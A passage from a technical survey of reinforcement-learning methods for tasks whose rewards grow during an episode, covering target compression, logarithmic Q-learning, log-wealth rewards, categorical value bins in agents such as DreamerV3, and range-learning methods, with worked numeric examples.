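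Another option is to normalise by the size of the TD errors. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) does this both in its loss and when choosing which experiences to replay. It beat the human baseline in all 57 games within 390 million frames, and reached that level 63 times as fast as Agent57 on average. Three other changes, including a better network, contributed to the result.

Schaul and colleagues argue against scaling by errors because the errors shrink as the estimates improve, and dividing by small errors can amplify noise. They demonstrated this with a linear model whose correct output was always zero. Error-based scaling sped up learning at first, but then the error jumped a thousandfold, and the cycle repeated indefinitely.

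### Scaling by state

A linear method can change the ratio between early and late errors only by using different scales in different states. Some recent methods do this, mostly for language models. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and normalises the rewards within that group. REINFORCE++ normalises across the whole batch instead. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) applies both kinds of normalisation to rewards for individual segments of an answer. Under GRPO, easy and hard prompts get different scales, but all segments of the answers to one prompt share the same scale. If later segments earned larger rewards, they would still dominate.

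*EasyPPO* (2026) comes closest to a remedy for progressive rewards. It trains a value network on partly written answers and proposes dividing the loss at each point by the standard deviation of the returns from that point. In tests on a 9-billion-parameter language model, prompts with more variable returns produced larger gradients, and the division greatly reduced this effect. A minimum divisor keeps the weight finite when all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward. With rewards of 0 or 1 and 16 answers per prompt, the minimum is 0.125, which gives such a prompt about twice the weight of one where a single answer succeeded.

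In a progressive game, dividing each state's loss by the standard deviation of its returns would help if that standard deviation grew in proportion to the size of the returns. For example, if returns vary by 10% in every state, the standard deviation is 0.1 for an early value of 1 and 100 for a late value of 1,000. The division would then make typical early and late gradients equal at the network's output. But a late state that always leads to exactly 1,000 points has a standard deviation of zero, so it would get the largest weight allowed despite its large value.

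The standard deviation is also harder to estimate in a game than for a language model, which can answer the same prompt 16 times. An Atari agent seldom returns to exactly the same screen, so it would need either a simulator that can restart from a saved position or a second network to predict the spread of returns. That network, too, would have to learn quantities that grow during the episode.

*Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a separate scale to each state when it updates the policy. The policy learns from the direction in which a small change of action would raise the estimated value. The strength of this signal varied so much between states that updates became severely imbalanced, so the method rescales each signal to the same strength. An early state then influences the policy as much as a late one. However, the method does not apply this rescaling to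 the value network that supplies the signal, and if that network's early estimates are wrong, they will influence the policy just as much.

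## Compressing large values with a square root or logarithm

Dividing every target by the same number leaves the ratio between early and late errors as it was, but taking a square root shrinks it. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, built this idea into deep Q-learning, and Dann and Thangarajah call the method target compression. The agent receives the game's real rewards, but its network learns a squashed action value, $\tilde Q = h(Q)$, where

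$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon x$$

The sign function makes negative values shrink in the same way as positive ones. Pohlen and colleagues set the small constant $\varepsilon$ to 0.01.

### How the update works

A squashed value and a raw reward are in different units, so the agent cannot simply add them. It first expands the next state's estimate with the inverse function $h^{-1}$, then adds the reward, and finally squashes the total:

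$$\tilde Q(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[h\!\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s',a')\big)\right) - \tilde Q(s,a)\right]$$

In the earlier pinball example, compression turns the early target of 69.4 and estimate of 50 into 8.08 and 6.64, so the TD error is 1.44 instead of 19.4. The late target of 694 and estimate of 500 become 32.3 and 26.4, so the error is 5.92 instead of 194. Compression therefore reduces the late error from ten times the early error to about four times.

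The effect depends on the size of the values:

| Value | Compressed value | Compressed size of a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 40.6 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,315 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,999 | 105 |

When the value grows from 1 to 1,000, the compressed value grows by a factor of only about 96. For the same percentage error, the late signal at the network's output is about 70 times the early one, instead of 1,000 times. The lower layers benefit even more if early and late states use separate features, because the late features then need smaller weights, and the worst ratio of late to early signal in those layers falls from a million to roughly 7,000.

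That is a large improvement, but at a factor of 70 the late phase still dominates training. Dann and Thangarajah estimate that in Ponglantis the method tolerates a roughly 100-fold jump in rewards, well short of the game's 1,000-fold jump.

Compression also weakens as values grow. The linear term $\varepsilon x$ overtakes the square root at $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 10,000, and beyond that the function is close to a straight line. Between 100,000 and 1,000,000, a tenfold rise in value is still 8.4-fold after compression. For a perfect player of Exponential Pong, the return rises 245-fold between the first rally and the last. Compression reduces this to 98-fold, while a square root without the linear term would reduce it to 16-fold. The linear term is there to limit how steep $h^{-1}$ can get, and hence how much the expansion step can magnify an error in the network's output. A smaller $\varepsilon$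 would keep compression strong up to larger values, but it would also loosen that limit.

Pohlen and colleagues tested compression in a large agent that also learned from recordings of an expert human player. On six Atari games, the agent trained stably without compression but scored much worse. It also did worse with Pop-Art in place of compression, although that comparison ran for only 40 hours. The set-up may have put Pop-Art at an unusual disadvantage, because the recordings put highly rewarding states into the training batches from the start, before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted.

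The agent used $\gamma = 0.999$, but compression alone did not make such a long horizon workable. The agent also needed a loss term that penalises updates for changing the next state's estimated value. Without that term, it learned faster at first, but then its performance collapsed.

### What the proofs cover

If every action has only one possible outcome, compression provably keeps the best policy. Each round of updates to the full table of values expands the values, applies an ordinary Bellman update and compresses the results with $h$. The compression at the end of one round cancels the expansion at the start of the next, so the sequence is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with a single compression at the end. The table converges to $h(Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ holds the optimal action values. Because $h$ is strictly increasing, the best action in each state stays the same.

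Chance breaks this cancellation, because the average of several square roots is not the square root of their average. For random tasks, Pohlen and colleagues prove only that the update is a contraction if the discount factor is small enough. A contraction brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor each time, so repeated updates settle on a single answer. Their condition is

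$$\gamma < \frac{1}{L_h\,L_{h^{-1}}}$$

where $L_h$ and $L_{h^{-1}}$ are the steepest slopes of the function and its inverse. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ these are 0.51 and 100, so $\gamma$ must be below about 0.02. An agent with that discount factor would ignore almost everything after the next reward. Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that they used a higher value and leave the question open.

The condition is much stricter than many tasks require because it combines the steepest slope of $h$, which occurs at zero, with the steepest slope of $h^{-1}$, which occurs only at enormous values. If no reward is negative, the two slopes that matter in each update are close to each other. Differentiating the target then shows that each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so the estimates converge for any $\gamma$ below 1.

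Large penalties are the dangerous case because they can cancel out the value of the next state. Suppose the next state is worth 1,000, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the reward is -990. The target before compression is zero, where $h$ is steepest, so a small error in the next state's compressed value becomes about 20 times as large in the compressed target. Exponential Pong has such penalties, since the penalty for conceding a point is as large as the reward for winning it.

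### A bias against gambles

Even if the agent converges, it may learn the wrong policy. Suppose one action always earns 400 points and another has an even chance of earning 1,000 or nothing. The second action is better because it earns 500 on average. But $h(400)$ is 23.0, while the average of $h(1{,}000)$ and $h(0)$ is 20.3, so an agent with target compression values the second action at only about 325 points and chooses the first.

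With losses, the agent is biased toward risk rather than away from it. It prefers a 50% chance of losing 1,000 to a certain loss of 400, even though the gamble loses 500 on average.

Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2022) proved in *Conjugated Discrete Distributions for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, for any strictly increasing compression function that treats gains and losses symmetrically and flattens steadily as gains grow, there is some random task in which the compressed update settles on a policy that is not optimal. To avoid this, they predict the probabilities of different compressed outcomes and expand each outcome before averaging. The gamble's compressed outcomes of 40.6 and 0 then expand to 1,000 and 0, which average 500.

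The bias could matter a lot with progressive rewards, because an early action may bring only a small chance of reaching a very valuable late phase. Suppose a risky move has a 10% chance of leading to a state worth 10,000 and otherwise earns nothing. Its average value is 1,000, but the agent would choose a guaranteed 320 instead. So although target compression gives the early phase more weight in training, it also makes the agent less willing to take risks to leave that phase.

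### Logarithmic Q-learning

A logarithm compresses large values more than a square root does. An estimate that is 1% too low is off by about 0.01 in natural logarithms whether the true value is 1 or 1,000,000, so early and late errors of the same percentage carry equal weight at the network's output. Given the argument about progressive rewards, this seems to be the weighting needed.

Van Seijen and colleagues developed logarithmic Q-learning for a different purpose, to make low discount factors usable on tasks like their 50-state chain. Their mapping replaces $h$ with

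$$f(x) = c \ln(x + \gamma^k) + d$$

The constant $\gamma^k$ keeps the logarithm finite when a value is zero. It also sets the smallest value that the agent can represent well, roughly that of a state $k$ steps away from a reward of 1. The constants $c$ and $d$ stretch and shift the result to suit the network. Van Seijen and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.96$ and $k = 100$ in Atari, which makes $\gamma^k$ about 0.017.

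Stronger compression brings a stronger bias. If the agent averaged logarithms directly, it would value the even chance of 1,000 or nothing at about 4 points. A step size normally does two jobs at once, averaging over random outcomes and averaging over the different states that share weights. Van Seijen and colleagues separate the two. The agent first moves part of the way towards the target $U$ in ordinary units:

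$$\hat U = f^{-1}(\tilde Q) + \beta_{\text{reg}}\left(U - f^{-1}(\tilde Q)\right)$$

It then takes a second step in logarithmic units:

$$\tilde Q \leftarrow \tilde Q + \beta_{\text{log}}\left(f(\hat U) - \tilde Q\right)$$

Suppose the current estimate for the gamble is 500 and $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ is 0.1. A win moves the intermediate target to 550 and a loss moves it to 450. The logarithm is nearly straight between those numbers, so the upward and downward corrections almost cancel. The estimate settles at about 474, so the agent prefers the gamble to a certain 400. With $\beta_{\text{reg}} = 0.01$, it would settle at about 497.

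Van Seijen and colleagues prove that, with a table of values, their method converges to the optimal action values if $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ shrinks to zero and the product of the two step sizes meets the usual conditions for Q-learning. They kept $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ at 0.1 in their Atari experiments, so some of the bias remained. Fatemi and Tavakoli later extended the approach from logarithms to a general class of mappings.

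Negative values need separate treatment because they have no logarithm. Adding a constant such as 1 to every value would avoid the problem, but $\ln(x+1)$ is almost a straight line near zero, so it barely changes the relative sizes of small action gaps. The signed logarithm "symlog", which some agents use to space their value bins, is also nearly straight there. Van Seijen and colleagues instead split each reward into a positive part and a negative part. The network learns a logarithmic value for each, and the agent converts both back to the original scale and subtracts the negative part's value from the positive part's before choosing an action. This only requires doubling the number of outputs.

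Their deep agent, LogDQN, performed well on 55 Atari games with $\gamma = 0.96$. Dann and Thangarajah describe its performance as comparable to DQN's with $\gamma = 0.99$. But they doubt that LogDQN would help with progressive rewards, for three reasons.

LogDQN was trained on clipped rewards with $\gamma = 0.96$, so no value could exceed 25. The network still had to represent values from about 0.017 to 25, a roughly 1,500-fold range, but that range came from delays before rewards rather than from growing rewards. Nobody appears to have tested whether the method works as well when a late reward is 1,000 times an early one.

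Second, LogDQN did significantly worse with $\gamma = 0.99$, which Dann and Thangarajah take as a possible sign of trouble with convergence. The evidence is weak. Van Seijen and colleagues compared discount factors on six games, using an older version of the agent with only one step size, and did not have time to repeat the comparison with the full method. The bias against gambles could explain the drop just as well, because the games repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which made their outcomes random.

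Third, a discount factor of 0.96 gives a horizon of only 25 steps, or less than two seconds of Atari play, which is too short to make bowling a spare worthwhile in *Bowling*. It would also discount rewards from a distant late phase to almost nothing. It may help the agent learn each phase, but it leaves the agent little reason to get from the early phase to the late one.

Dann and Thangarajah also considered using a logarithm in the update of Pohlen and colleagues to handle Exponential Pong. They note that the contraction proof would not apply, because the slope of the logarithm's inverse, an exponential, has no upper limit. The proof does not cover the square root at any practical discount factor either, so the choice between the two functions depends on experiments. No one has tested a logarithm with unclipped rewards on strongly progressive tasks.

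### Other non-linear Bellman equations

Target compression and logarithmic Q-learning both belong to a larger family. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, replace the usual sum of reward and discounted value with an arbitrary function of the two:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(R, v(S'))\right]$$

Here $R$ is the next reward and $S'$ is the next state. Ordinary Q-learning uses $f(r,v) = r + \gamma v$, where $v$ is the value of the best next action. $f$ can transform only the reward, as clipping does, only the next state's value, or the whole target, as target compression does.

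As an example of the last kind, van Hasselt and colleagues propose power discounting, which for positive values and its simplest setting is

$$g(v) = (v+1)^{\gamma} - 1$$

This discounts large values more heavily than small ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one step of delay reduces a value of 1 by 1.4% and a value of 1,000 by 6.7%. The value of earning 1 point at every step forever is about 29, and the value of earning 100 points at every step is about 1,430. The second is about 49 times the first, but under ordinary discounting it would be 100 times.

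However, power discounting makes a distant late phase even harder to take into account. A state worth 1,000 that lies 100 steps away counts for 366 points under ordinary discounting but 11.5 under power discounting. Power discounting also makes agents risk-averse. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a certain move to a state worth 1 has a discounted value of 0.41. A 1% chance of reaching a state worth 200 has an average value of 2 before discounting, but 0.13 after.

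Van Hasselt and colleagues do not treat such changes in preference as errors, because their equations define what a state is worth, just as the choice of $\gamma$ does. Researchers routinely train agents on discounted rewards and then judge them by undiscounted scores, because the discounted problem is easier to learn. A non-linear equation might likewise be a useful substitute for the real goal. This is a reasonable defence of target compression, which has worked well in Atari despite its bias, but it applies only where the substitute leads to good behaviour. An agent that avoids a worthwhile risk early on may never reach the later rewards that would reveal the mistake.

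In the same work, van Hasselt and colleagues show that transforming rewards can change which outcomes an agent prefers. When an episode has a single reward at the end, a suitable transformation of that reward makes an ordinary discounted agent rank outcomes as if it discounted hyperbolically, a pattern that fits data on humans and animals. The match disappears when rewards are frequent or random.

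### Rewarding growth instead of gains

Compressing each reward separately is simpler than compressing values, but it usually changes the goal even without randomness. If the agent learns from the square roots of its rewards, 100 rewards of 1 add up to 100, while a single reward of 1,000 counts for only about 32.

Compound investing allows a better solution. Let $W_t$ be the investor's wealth after period $t$, and let the reward be the change in its logarithm:

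$$\tilde r_t = \ln W_t - \ln W_{t-1}$$

A 5% gain then gives a reward of about 0.049 whether the investor has 100 dollars or a million, so the rewards are no longer progressive. The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up, leaving $\ln W_T - \ln W_0$. If outcomes are deterministic and rewards are undiscounted, the plan with the highest total reward also produces the most wealth. If outcomes are random, the agent maximises expected log wealth instead of expected wealth, which can lead to very different behaviour.

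*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a coin toss. An agent starts with 100 and chooses what fraction $F$ of its wealth to bet in each round. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%. Expected wealth grows by a factor of $1 + 0.05F$ per round, so betting everything maximises it.

After two rounds of betting everything, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The average has risen to 110.25, but only one agent in four has gained. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so typical wealth falls by about 5% per round. Over many rounds, almost every agent loses nearly all its wealth, while a tiny and shrinking fraction becomes so rich that the average keeps rising. Such processes are called non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many agents differs from what a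 single agent experiences over time.

Expected log growth per round is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left[(1+0.5F)(1-0.4F)\right]$$

which is highest at $F = 0.25$. This is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that dates from 1956. Typical wealth then grows by about 0.6% per round, which turns 100 into roughly 50,000 over 1,000 rounds.

Baumann and colleagues trained PPO on this game with different rewards and then ran each trained agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds:

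| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The results for log wealth are close to what a constant bet of 10% would give, so the agent seems to have been more cautious than the Kelly criterion recommends. The agent trained on raw wealth did learn to pursue a high average. Over a million runs, its mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included some of the rare enormous wins.

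In this experiment, the agent trained on raw wealth failed most of the time because its goal favoured risky bets. It could have failed this way even with perfectly accurate value estimates, so a better-trained network would not solve the problem. The experiment does not test whether large late rewards damage early play, which is a separate problem with compounding rewards. Whether log wealth is the right goal depends on who bears the losses. It suits an investor who faces a single long series of bets, but a fund that pools many independent bets over a few rounds might reasonably care more about average wealth.

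The learned transformation in the table offers a way to choose a squashing function from data. The method estimates how the variance $v(u)$ of the next reward depends on the total so far, $u$, and then computes

$$h(x) = \int^x \frac{1}{\sqrt{v(u)}}\,du$$

In the coin toss, the typical reward is proportional to current wealth, so the variance $v(u)$ is proportional to $u^2$ and the integral is a logarithm. If the variance grew only in proportion to $u$, the integral would be a square root. The right amount of compression therefore depends on how quickly rewards grow in the task.

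The method needs a complete record of returns before it can learn the transformation, so it doesn't fit agents like DQN that update after individual steps. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews an alternative that works with Q-learning. It mixes the usual return with an estimate of the long-run growth rate, calculated as a geometric mean over a sliding window of recent steps. So far researchers have applied these methods only to fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. It is also unclear how discounting should enter the theory. With a discount factor below 1, the logarithmic rewards no longer add up to the change in log wealth, because early growth counts for more than late growth.

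In principle, a game-playing agent could use the same trick by learning from changes in the logarithm of its score. In Exponential Pong, a player who wins the first $n$ points has a total of $2^n - 1$, so $\ln(\text{total} + 1)$ rises by the same 0.69 with each one, and every point counts equally, as in ordinary *Pong*. But if the player then concedes a point, the reward is $-2^n$ and the total drops to $-1$, where $\ln(\text{total} + 1)$ is undefined.

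## Predicting value as a distribution over bins

Categorical value learning limits how large errors can get, while target compression only shrinks large ones. The agent uses a fixed list of possible values, called bins, and its network predicts a probability for each one. The estimated action value is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. If the network assigns 70% to 6 points and 30% to 7, the estimate is 6.3.

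For each action the network has one output per bin (Spectral DQN also has several outputs per action). A softmax function turns these outputs, the logits $l_i$, into probabilities:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i \hat p_i\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the value of bin $i$. The agent computes its usual training target, encodes it as a set of target probabilities $p_i$, and reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets:

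$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log \hat p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} = \hat p_i - p_i$$

This gradient is a difference between two probabilities and does not contain the bin values, so it lies between -1 and 1 whether the bin stands for 10 points or 10 million.

The lower layers should benefit too, because a categorical network represents a larger value by moving probability to higher bins, without needing larger weights in the last layer.

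The softmax alone does not keep gradients from growing if the agent applies a squared loss to the weighted average $Q$. The gradient for each logit is then $(Q-y)\,\hat p_i\,(z_i - Q)$, where $y$ is the training target, so it grows with the error and the bin values. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, tried this combination on Atari and found no gain over an ordinary squared loss.

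### Encoding a target

A training target rarely equals one of the bin values. The two-hot encoding splits the probability between the bins on either side of it:

$$p_k = \frac{z_{k+1} - y}{z_{k+1} - z_k}, \qquad p_{k+1} = \frac{y - z_k}{z_{k+1} - z_k}$$

If the bins are whole numbers, a target of 6.3 gets a probability of 0.7 on 6 and 0.3 on 7.

The Gaussian histogram loss, or HL-Gauss, centres a bell curve on the target and gives each bin the area of the curve that falls within it. Imani and White proposed it in 2018 for ordinary regression. Farebrother and colleagues usually set the curve's standard deviation to 0.75 of a bin width, which gives these probabilities for 6.3:

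| Bin | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.008 | 0.135 | 0.462 | 0.340 | 0.053 | 0.002 |

Both rows have a mean of 6.3. The two-hot encoding treats a prediction of 5 as no better than a prediction of 9, while HL-Gauss assigns more probability to the nearer bin.

The width of HL-Gauss's bell curve is a fixed setting that doesn't depend on how much returns vary. C51, introduced in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017), predicts that variation. It takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies each bin value by $\gamma$, adds the reward, and splits each probability between the nearest bins. With 51 bins, C51 reached a median Atari score of 178% of human performance, compared with 79% for DQN. But Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss scored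 higher than C51, so the cross-entropy loss may matter more than predicting variation.

### The range problem

C51's bins are equally spaced from -10 to 10, a range Bellemare and colleagues chose after preliminary tests on five games. Any target above 10 counts as 10. The agent otherwise followed the 2015 DQN's training, including its clipped rewards. With unclipped rewards, the pinball targets of 69.4 and 694 would both become 10, and so would the values of all reasonable actions in both states.

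A wider range causes the opposite problem. Suppose about a hundred bins sit at 0, 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to a million. An early value of 1 then gets a probability of 0.9999 on the first bin and 0.0001 on the second. The encoding is still exact, but an error of 0.01 in the value changes each probability by only a millionth.

When the prediction and the target lie between the same two bins, the two-hot gradient is the error divided by the distance between the bins. Evenly spaced bins therefore act much like a linear scale for small errors and leave the ratio between early and late errors unchanged. The gradient's limit of 1 matters only for errors of about one bin width or more. For early and late errors to have similar weight, the bins must be further apart at larger values.

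DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), spaces its bins this way. It uses a logarithm that also works for negative numbers, and the inverse of that logarithm:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \operatorname{symexp}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(e^{|x|}-1\right)$$

The bins are at symexp of evenly spaced numbers from -20 to 20, so they extend to about 485 million in each direction. If those numbers were integers, the non-negative bins would start at 0, 1.7, 6.4, 19.1, 53.6 and 147.4. The table compares the gradients that such bins and the equally spaced bins above would give for a 1% error, assuming that the prediction and the target lie between the same two bins.

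| Value | 1% error | Gradient, equal bins | Gradient, exponential bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.010 |

With exponential bins, the gradients differ by slightly more than a factor of two, although the values span five orders of magnitude. In the pinball example, the largest component of the gradient is about 0.17 for the early state and 0.28 for the late one, a much smaller difference than with target compression.

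### Averaging in points

Exponential bins weight errors roughly as a logarithm would, but without its bias against gambles. Given an even chance of 1,000 points or nothing, an agent that averaged symlog values would get half of 6.91, which converts back to about 31 points.

DreamerV3 instead averages the bin values in points. With the whole-number spacing, the two-hot code for 1,000 is 0.138 on the bin at 402.4 and 0.862 on the one at 1,095.6. The network minimizes cross-entropy by predicting the average of the codes it trains on. Here that average is 0.5 on zero, 0.069 on 402.4 and 0.431 on 1,095.6. The weighted average of these bins is 500, the correct value.

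This works because the two-hot code for each target averages exactly to that target. HL-Gauss on exponential bins would not have this property, because a bell curve that is symmetric in logarithms extends further above the target than below it when measured in points. With the whole-number spacing and a standard deviation of 0.75, large values would come out more than 30% too high. Bootstrapping would compound this error, though finer bins would reduce it.

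With progressive rewards, averaging over the bins could turn a tiny misplaced probability into a large error. One of the whole-number bins is at about 1.2 million. If training on late states leaves an early state with a probability of 0.00001 on that bin, the early estimate rises by 12 points, which is a large error for a state worth 1. Yet the gradient that would correct this probability is also only 0.00001. Bellemare and colleagues mention the same kind of insensitivity in losses that compare probabilities without regard to the values attached to them. If the stray probability is the same for every action, the agent's choice doesn't change, but a small difference between actions could reverse it.

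A bound in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) points to the same problem. Apart from errors from cutting off the range, the squared error in value is at most a constant times the mismatch between the two distributions times the square of the largest bin value. If the bins extend to 485 million, the bound guarantees almost nothing about the accuracy of a value near 1, even when the mismatch is tiny.

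Because their bins reach enormous values, Hafner and colleagues set the output weights to zero at the start, so that all bins are equally likely and the positive and negative ones cancel. They also add up the positive and negative bins separately, from small to large, to limit rounding errors.

### Evidence from Atari and growing targets

Nobody appears to have tested a categorical agent on Ponglantis, Exponential Pong or any similarly progressive task. Dann and Thangarajah compared their method only with Pop-Art and target compression, and later work on categorical agents uses standard benchmarks. The idea that these agents suit strongly progressive rewards is therefore inferred from the limit on the gradient.

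Farebrother and colleagues provided much of the general evidence for categorical learning. They trained DQN on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames, with five runs per game, and changed only how it learned values. All the categorical agents used 51 bins from -10 to 10. HL-Gauss beat the squared loss in about three quarters of the games, and by at least 10% in half of them. The two-hot encoding did worse than the squared loss.

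These gains probably had little to do with large rewards, because the experiments followed the 2015 DQN's set-up. In the main experiment, the games randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Without this randomness, HL-Gauss and the squared loss performed about equally well. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage also disappeared when the agent learned the value of a fixed policy from recorded games, instead of always using the best next action in its targets. HL-Gauss therefore seems to help with noisy targets and with targets that shift as the policy changes.

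Another of their experiments adapted the image task of Lyle and colleagues, which adds a constant to every target. The constant rose from 0 to 32 in steps of 8, and the network trained for 5,000 updates at each level, with new random targets each time. Over 30 runs, a network with a squared loss gradually lost its ability to fit the larger targets quickly. Networks with two-hot or HL-Gauss targets tended to reach the same error at every level, and HL-Gauss did better than two-hot.

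This result supports part of the argument by showing that a categorical loss can keep large targets from damaging a network's later learning. But every target grew at the same time, so the network never had to fit small and large values together. The researchers also knew the targets' final size in advance and set the bins to run from -40 to 40, whereas an agent that had never reached *Atlantis* would not have that information.

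### DreamerV3 on games with growing scores

DreamerV3 has been tested on a game with progressive rewards, although not an extreme one. The algorithm learns a model of its environment and trains on continuations of real experience that the model generates. Its critic network estimates values, and its actor network chooses actions. Hafner and colleagues applied it to more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

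*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that its agent scored 940,631 in *Video Pinball* after 200 million frames. PPO scored 382,306, and MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, scored 775,304. The human reference score is 17,668, but the record is over 89 million.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bins. MuZero also uses a two-hot encoding, and PPO differs from DreamerV3 in many other ways. DreamerV3's network learns its features mainly by reconstructing its observations, a task that doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. Learning features this way might protect early play from interference regardless of the critic's loss.

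Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3's components more directly by removing them one at a time on 14 tasks. The exponential bins improved performance on average, though each component mattered only for some tasks. DreamerV3 also set a new record on BSuite, a collection of 468 small test configurations, and improved especially on the tests of robustness to reward scale. Those tests concern the overall size of rewards, however, and an agent can handle that without handling rewards that grow within an episode.

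Even if the critic's estimates are accurate, the actor can reintroduce the imbalance. DreamerV3 divides the actor's learning signal by a running estimate of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns, and adds a bonus for random behaviour with a weight of 0.0003. Suppose the gap is 1,000 and two early actions differ in value by 0.1 points. The scaled difference is 0.0001, and the policy that best balances it against the bonus picks the better action only 58% of the time. If the actions differ by 1 point, it picks the better one 97% of the time. At either rate, an agent that needs a hundred correct early decisions in a row would rarely reach the late phase.

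### Bins combined with reward scaling

Recent agents for robot control often use a categorical critic and scale each task's rewards by a single factor. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* does this in its multi-task agent to keep values within the critic's fixed range. The paper tests the agent on 283 tasks, including robot control and 26 Atari games.

An experiment on nine tasks with a simulated humanoid compared an ordinary squared loss, a squared loss with scaled rewards, and a cross-entropy loss with scaled rewards. Under the ordinary squared loss, losses and gradients varied widely in size between tasks. Scaling the rewards partly fixed this, and adding the cross-entropy loss balanced the tasks better and improved performance as the agent moved from one task to many. This is encouraging for progressive rewards because the tasks shared one network, much as early and late phases of a task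 do. However, each task had its own scale, whereas two phases of the same task would share a single scale.

A larger critic with normalisation layers accounted for about 60% of the agent's total improvement, so the cross-entropy loss was not the main reason for its success. Gradients from different tasks conflicted less often as the network grew, so a larger network could reduce interference by itself.

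SimbaV2, from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same combination. It also keeps the weights and features of its layers at a fixed length, which further limits runaway growth. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on both agents, describes their critics as predicting probabilities over equally spaced bins in a fixed range.

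Scaling rewards to fit equally spaced bins would probably make early values hard to distinguish in a strongly progressive task. The scaling keeps late values within range, but it crowds early values near zero, where the bins are no closer together than elsewhere. Suppose an agent has 101 bins from -5 to 5 and scales its rewards so that a return of 10,000 becomes 5. Neighbouring bins are then 200 points apart, so if the returns of two early actions differ by 1 point, their target probabilities differ by only 0.005.

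*Start Classifying* (2026) also fixes the range beforehand when training critics for language models with HL-Gauss. A fixed range is less of a problem where rewards have known limits, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one.

### Learning the range during training

Chang, Osa and Harada developed a method called DySEL that adjusts the range as the agent learns. A narrow range gives finer bins but cuts off large targets, while a wide one does the reverse. DySEL balances the two by minimising

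$$\alpha \max\left(|v_{\min}|, |v_{\max}|\right) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,L \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad 1 - Z \le \epsilon$$

Here $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the ends of the range, $L$ is the cross-entropy, and $Z$ is the share of the target's bell curve that lies inside the range. $\alpha$ sets how strongly a narrow range is favoured, and $\epsilon$ is the largest share of the curve that may lie outside it. An earlier method, Adaptive HL-Gaussian (2025), also adjusts the range but has no such coverage constraint.

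Both parts of the objective were necessary. Without the penalty on width, the range grew towards infinity, because the agent can reduce the cross-entropy to zero by making the bins so wide that every target falls into the same one. Without the coverage constraint, the range became too narrow for tasks such as making a simulated cheetah run.

Chang and colleagues tested DySEL on 11 simulated control tasks, with ten runs of three million steps each. They compared it with HL-Gauss over a fixed range of -100 to 100, and gave both methods 128 bins. DySEL performed about as well on most tasks and clearly better on some, especially those with a humanoid. Reusing DySEL's final range as a fixed range for HL-Gauss improved results on two tasks, where that range suited all of training. On others, such as making a fish swim, growing the range gradually worked better.

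With DySEL, an agent would not need to know the size of the late rewards in advance. But at any moment, DySEL uses one range of equally spaced bins for every state. Once that range includes values of 1,000, 128 bins are at least about 8 points apart. The ranges it learned were nearly symmetric around zero, so in a game with no negative returns, about half the bins would be wasted on negative values and the spacing would double. The agent would therefore become less able to distinguish between values in the early phase just as it began to reach the late one.

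## Splitting rewards by size: Spectral DQN

Pop-Art, target compression and categorical learning were developed for other problems, but Dann and Thangarajah designed Spectral DQN for progressive rewards. They required that training targets stay bounded however large the rewards become, and that small-reward states still produce meaningful errors after the agent has found large rewards. Reward clipping meets both requirements but discards the size of the rewards. Pop-Art fails the second because it shrinks the early errors to almost nothing once it has adapted to the late phase.

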